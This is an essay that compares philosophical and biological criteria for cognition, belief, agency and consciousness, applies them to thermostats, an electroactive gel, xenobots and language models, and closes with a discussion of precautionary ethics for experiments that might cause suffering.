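Abramson and Levin suggest placing new organisms on the scale by experiment. A thermostat and its boiler use feedback but do not predict. The metal strip inside the thermostat is passive on its own, because the warmth of the room supplies the energy that bends it. The gel is also passive, because the applied voltage supplies its energy. If we include the computer and the paddle, the system is active and signals from the ball guide it, but nothing measures the gap between the paddle and the ball.

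A xenobot supplies its own energy, but nobody has found a final state that its swimming is directed towards. Its ability to close a wound is a better candidate for purposeful behaviour. A language model that revises a program until the program passes every test uses feedback, and it can also plan for future events, so it reaches the top of the scale.

The scale does not take learning into account, so it ranks a torpedo that extrapolates its target's path above a *Stentor* that habituates to taps, even if the torpedo never changes how it responds.

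### Belief as successful prediction

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposes a criterion for having beliefs, which draws on three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that having beliefs involves nothing more.

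Dennett argues that beliefs are more than an observer's interpretation, because the intentional stance works only when it captures a real pattern, whoever adopts it. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a human body. They could foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares. But the broker could have placed the order with many other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who did not see that the broker wanted shares would miss this pattern.

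By this criterion, a thermostat has a few very simple beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. These beliefs are barely about rooms, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. If engineers gave it more ways to sense and change the temperature, its internal states would become more closely tied to heating, until it could not do any other job. Dennett thinks there is no particular stage in this process at which real belief begins.

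The intentional stance adds little to predictions of the gel's behavior. If someone reversed the link between the gel and the paddle, a rational player that wanted to hit the ball would change its play once it began to miss, but the gel would carry on as before. No one has shown that attributing beliefs and desires to a xenobot predicts its path better than its shape and cilia do.

The strategy works well on language models. Someone who asks a model to find the cheapest train that arrives before noon can predict what it will look for without knowing anything about its weights. The strategy works less well in unusual cases. For example, GPT-5 often gave the textbook answer to altered illusions, which an observer would not have predicted by asking what a rational viewer ought to see. Dennett expects the strategy to fail sometimes with people too, and thinks that where it fails, there may be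 no fact about exactly what someone believes.

### Ranking systems by how to control them

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) applies a similar idea to control. He proposes ranking systems on an "axis of persuadability" by which kind of intervention changes their behaviour most efficiently.

| Example | Most efficient way to change its behaviour | What the controller can ignore |
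|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Alter its parts | Very little |
| Thermostat | Reset its target | How it reaches the target |
| Animal | Train it | How it changes itself |
| Person | Give it a good argument | How the argument changes its plans |

A trainer can teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts by rewarding correct choices. Getting the pigeon to make the same distinction by controlling its neurons one at a time is far beyond current technology.

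Levin argues that neither a system's material nor its origin determines its place on the axis. Engineers could build a series of hybrids, from a robot with a few human brain cells to a human brain with a few electronic parts, and no percentage of living cells would mark the start of real cognition. If evolution can produce minds by selecting among random changes, Levin sees no reason why engineering could not.

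The argument about evolution shows that engineered minds are possible, and Levin leaves it to experiments to determine what any particular system can do. The argument from hybrids is weaker, because cognition could come in degrees and still be completely absent from many systems. Similarly, there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men have no hair at all.

An experimenter can change how the gel plays only by rearranging the electrodes or rewriting the formula that places the paddle, so the gel belongs near the clock. Vibration can change a xenobot's path, but nobody has shown that xenobots can be trained.

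Levin distinguishes being moved by an argument from being triggered by a signal, so being able to change a language model's behaviour by writing to it is not enough to place it near the human end of his scale. An experimenter could test the difference by giving a model sound and nonsensical arguments for the same conclusion, matched for length and tone. If the model changed its answer 70 per cent of the time after sound arguments and 20 per cent after nonsense, the reasoning would be affecting its answers. If the figures were 70 and 68 per cent, the text would be acting more like a signal.

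A system's rank also depends on the tools available. An easy, precise way to reset neurons might make rewiring a pigeon more efficient than training it, although the pigeon's abilities would be the same. Levin accepts that rankings depend on the observer and may change, but this makes the axis a better guide to engineering than to a system's own abilities.

### Do these criteria let in everything?

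Dennett raises the objection that even a lectern might qualify, since we could predict that it will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that this prediction gives us nothing new, because we already knew that the lectern would not move and invented a belief and a desire to fit. Levin replies similarly about a vacuum flask, which keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold. Supposing that the flask knows which to do does not improve on the predictions of thermodynamics or help anyone build a better flask.

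These replies exclude lecterns and flasks, but not thermostats. Dennett even says the strategy works a little on lightning, because an electrician explained how to protect a pump by saying that lightning wants the best path to the ground.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a stricter test called the unity condition. Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single link between stimulus and movement covers every case, so we don't need to mention a desire for food. But if an animal runs, swims or climbs in response to different sights and smells, and these episodes share only a tendency to bring it food, then a desire for food explains something that no single mechanism does.

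The thermostat and the gel fail this test. A language model may pass, because people can ask it to sort a list in different languages and wordings, and it can write programs that have little in common except that they sort lists.

Bennett also considers what would justify a new prediction. Suppose an animal has found food by running and climbing, and now needs to dig for it. If its past successes were a coincidence, they would give us no reason to expect digging. Evolution could provide a reason, because the animal inherited mechanisms that survived by getting its ancestors food. Learning could also provide one, because the animal may have discovered that digging works. Bennett concludes that either is enough, and allows in passing that deliberate creation could be too.

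This argument matters for a basal xenobot because nobody designed it and selection did not shape its form. If a xenobot reached food in several different ways, researchers would need evidence that it had learned to reach food, or that its cells had inherited a suitable mechanism from frogs, before they could rely on the goal of finding food to predict what it would do next.

### Requiring a living body

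Another way to exclude thermostats is to require that a cognitive system be alive. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that all living things are cognitive, because they keep producing and repairing themselves as their surroundings change. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, object that this makes the word "cognition" redundant, since the criterion does not distinguish a rabbit's cognition from a carrot's.

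Van Duijn and colleagues propose that minimal cognition requires a self-producing, living system with a mechanism that coordinates sensing and movement. When glucose runs short and lactose is available, for example, the bacterium *E. coli* switches on genes for digesting lactose. They count this as metabolism, because only the cell's own chemistry changes. They regard swimming towards food as minimal cognition, because the bacterium changes its position and so improves the conditions in which its chemistry works.

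The bacterium controls its movement with two chemical pathways. The faster one carries signals from the receptors to the motors in milliseconds. The slower one adjusts the receptors over seconds or minutes, so their state reflects recent conditions and serves as a short memory. Anyone who thinks cognition requires neurons has to explain what neurons do that these pathways cannot.

The thermostat, the gel and the language model fail this criterion because they are not alive. Putting the language model in a robot would give it sensors and motors but no metabolism. The xenobot comes closest, since its cells are alive and vibration changes how it swims. But swimming faster does not seem to help its metabolism, and it is unclear whether the whole xenobot or only each of its cells counts as a self-producing system.

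Van Duijn and colleagues define cognition as a particular kind of physical process, not by what it achieves. This is their main disagreement with Dennett and Levin, who would accept any mechanism that produced the right behaviour. However, van Duijn and colleagues' reasons support a requirement for self-maintenance better than a requirement for life. *Wetware network-based AI* requires self-maintenance but not life. The gel would still fail this test, because the voltage gradually breaks it down and it does not rebuild itself.

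### Unlimited associative learning

The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka look for a kind of learning that would indicate consciousness. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call it a "transition marker", a sign that a lineage has passed from non-conscious to conscious life. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* defines unlimited associative learning as learning with practically no limit to the associations that can form among stimuli or the actions that reinforcement can strengthen.

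The number is so large because features can be combined. An animal that can detect ten features, such as a colour or a smell, has ten possible cues if it can learn only about single features, but 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, if it can learn about any combination of them.

An experimenter could test for learning about combinations by giving a xenobot a shock after light alone and after vibration alone, but never after both together. A learner that adds the strengths of separate cues, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, can't solve this problem. With equal numbers of each kind of trial, equal learning rates and a maximum strength of 1, each cue would settle at about 1/3. The learner would then expect a shock most strongly, at about 2/3, when both cues were present, even though no shock would follow. To succeed, a learner has to treat the combination as a cue in its own right.

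Ginsburg and Jablonka's framework also requires that the subject be able to learn despite a delay between the cue and the outcome, use one learned cue to learn about another, and revise the value of what it has learned.

*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, explains why they chose learning as a criterion for consciousness. If we judge animals by how closely they behave like people, we may credit them with consciousness too easily, and if we look for a human-like cortex, we may deny it to most animals without good reason. Some kinds of learning don't show consciousness, because people can learn to fear stimuli they do not consciously perceive.

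This marker is harder to apply to systems without an evolutionary history. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* argues that the processes behind this kind of learning resemble the properties of consciousness, and that sentience first emerged during the Cambrian as selection favoured such learning. An engineered system might learn just as flexibly through very different processes. *How to Live in the Moment* argues that evolutionary reasoning alone can't adequately test what consciousness does, and that the evidence must come mainly from experiments on people and other animals. If such experiments showed that people can't learn in this way without consciousness, the marker would be more convincing in a biobot, though the biobot might still learn through different processes.

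Levin discussed the framework for engineered beings in 2021. In the 2022 paper, Levin treats unlimited associative learning as one stage on a continuum and doubts that true cognition suddenly appeared in any one generation. Researchers could use engineered systems to help study that continuum by adding the component abilities one at a time. They would still be measuring learning, and could not directly measure when experience began, if it did.

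The thermostat and the gel have shown no associative learning, and no one has reported it in a xenobot. This does not prove that xenobots lack experience, since a conscious system might lack the marker. Within a conversation, a language model can learn that a lamp and a buzzer predict a fault together but not separately, and the combinations it can use have no obvious limit. But Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, connect this learning to goal-directed behaviour driven by physiological needs whose priority can change. A language model has no such needs, so it passes only if the marker does not require them.

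### Agency and frames of reference

Engineers who study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, want a definition of an agent that they can apply mathematically. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start with four conditions. An agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can't apply any of these conditions without first making a choice, and call the set of choices a reference frame.

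Whether a system appears to have a goal can depend on where we draw its boundary. The gel alone has no apparent goal, but the gel together with the formula that places the paddle might have one. For a xenobot, we have to choose whether the whole ball or each of its cells counts as the system. For a language model, we have to choose between the model alone and the model with its transcript.

To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, Abel and colleagues draw on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An installed thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton's team counts the thermostat and the process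 that created it, taken together, as an agent. The design history matters here only because the observer has chosen to include it.

Behaviour alone can't identify a system's goal. In reinforcement learning, a goal is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the best behaviour is whatever earns the highest expected total. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every behaviour is equally good, so this reward function fits anything a system does. Researchers have to rule it out with an extra assumption, such as a preference for certain kinds of goal. Without one, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.

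Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. A thermostat adapts in the sense that it responds differently to warm and cold rooms, but not in the sense that its response to a given temperature changes.

A property can be real even if it depends on a reference frame. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are measurable. Physicists have exact rules for converting one speed into the other, but Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of an agent's reference frame nor a formal proof of their claim. Some of their examples may also show only that a word has several meanings. If "adapts" means changing the response to the same temperature, for example, every observer should agree that an ordinary thermostat does not adapt.

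### Where the criteria disagree

| Criterion | Thermostat | Gel | Xenobot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of purpose | Feedback | Passive on its own | Active, purpose uncertain | Feedback and prediction |
| Dennett's stance | Works a little | Adds little | No known benefit | Works well, with gaps |
| Levin's axis | Reset its target | Rewire it | Signals work, training untested | Instructions, perhaps arguments |
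| Living sensorimotor system | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Unlimited associative learning | No | Not shown | Not shown | Depends on the role of needs |
| Agency | Include the designer? | Include the formula? | Whole ball or cells? | Include the transcript? |

The language model does best on prediction and control, but the xenobot is the only one of the four that might qualify if cognition requires life. More experiments would not resolve this disagreement between the criteria. Even if researchers knew everything about how a language model works, van Duijn and colleagues could still deny that it has cognition, on the grounds that it has no metabolism, and Dennett could still say that it has beliefs, because the intentional stance predicts its behavior.

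The criteria are therefore most useful for different purposes. Levin's axis can help an engineer decide whether to try training a construct before rewiring it. Van Duijn's account suggests where to look for the evolutionary origins of cognition, and unlimited associative learning is most directly relevant to welfare. None of them establishes cognition in general without first assuming what cognition is. None requires the whole system to have evolved by natural selection, although the argument for unlimited associative learning uses evolution as evidence.

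### The costs of getting it wrong

A false positive credits a system with an ability it lacks, and a false negative overlooks one it has. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2018 that the evidence researchers require before attributing mental states to animals should reflect the costs of these errors. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let p be the probability that a system can suffer, H the harm of leaving it unprotected if it can, and B the burden of protecting it if it can't. Protection is worthwhile if:

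p × H > (1 − p) × B

This is the same as p > B / (B + H). If the harm would be nine times as bad as the burden, protection is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 10 per cent. No one can calculate that probability precisely for a xenobot. Still, the formula shows why we might have enough evidence to take a precaution but far too little to claim that xenobots suffer.

Levin thinks that scientists worry too much about false positives, partly because of Morgan's canon, and that false negatives do serious harm in medicine as well as ethics. If networks of genes can learn, for example, doctors might be able to time doses of a drug so that a patient's cells do not habituate to it. Researchers who assumed that only rewiring could change these networks would not look for such a treatment. But false positives can also mislead the public and lead to unnecessary protections, which can delay research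 that would help patients.

Vocabulary can make false positives more likely. In 2019 Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina warned AI researchers to be careful with rich psychological terms, such as "awareness" and "agency", because they may imply more about a system than its behaviour supports. Levin gives nearly the opposite advice, arguing against quotation marks around words such as "knows" because knowing and "knowing" differ only in degree. Part of the difficulty is that ordinary language has few words for intermediate cases. Van Duijn and colleagues quote Donald Davidson's remark that between mindless nature and thought, "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between".

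Abramson and Levin recommend tying each term for learning to the procedure that produced the behaviour, because even "classical conditioning" covers at least four procedures that may not have the same effect. Putting a term in quotation marks does not describe what the system did. "Xenobots sped up more at the light after paired training than after unpaired training" is longer than "xenobots learned to fear the light", but it does not suggest an emotion that nobody measured.

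The consequences of error are most immediate when the experiment itself might cause harm. Abramson and Levin recommend using electric shocks and advise finding the smallest one that produces a response, but they do not discuss whether the organism might suffer. Learning to avoid shock is part of the evidence that animals can suffer, so a researcher might obtain that evidence only after giving many shocks.

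The risk of suffering is probably small for a basal xenobot, which has no neurons, but harder to dismiss for a neurobot or an organoid of human brain cells. A laboratory could begin by testing habituation to light or gentle vibration, and then pair a weak vibration with a moderately stronger one. If it still needed to use shocks, it could limit their strength and number in advance. These precautions take little effort, so even a small chance of suffering could justify them.
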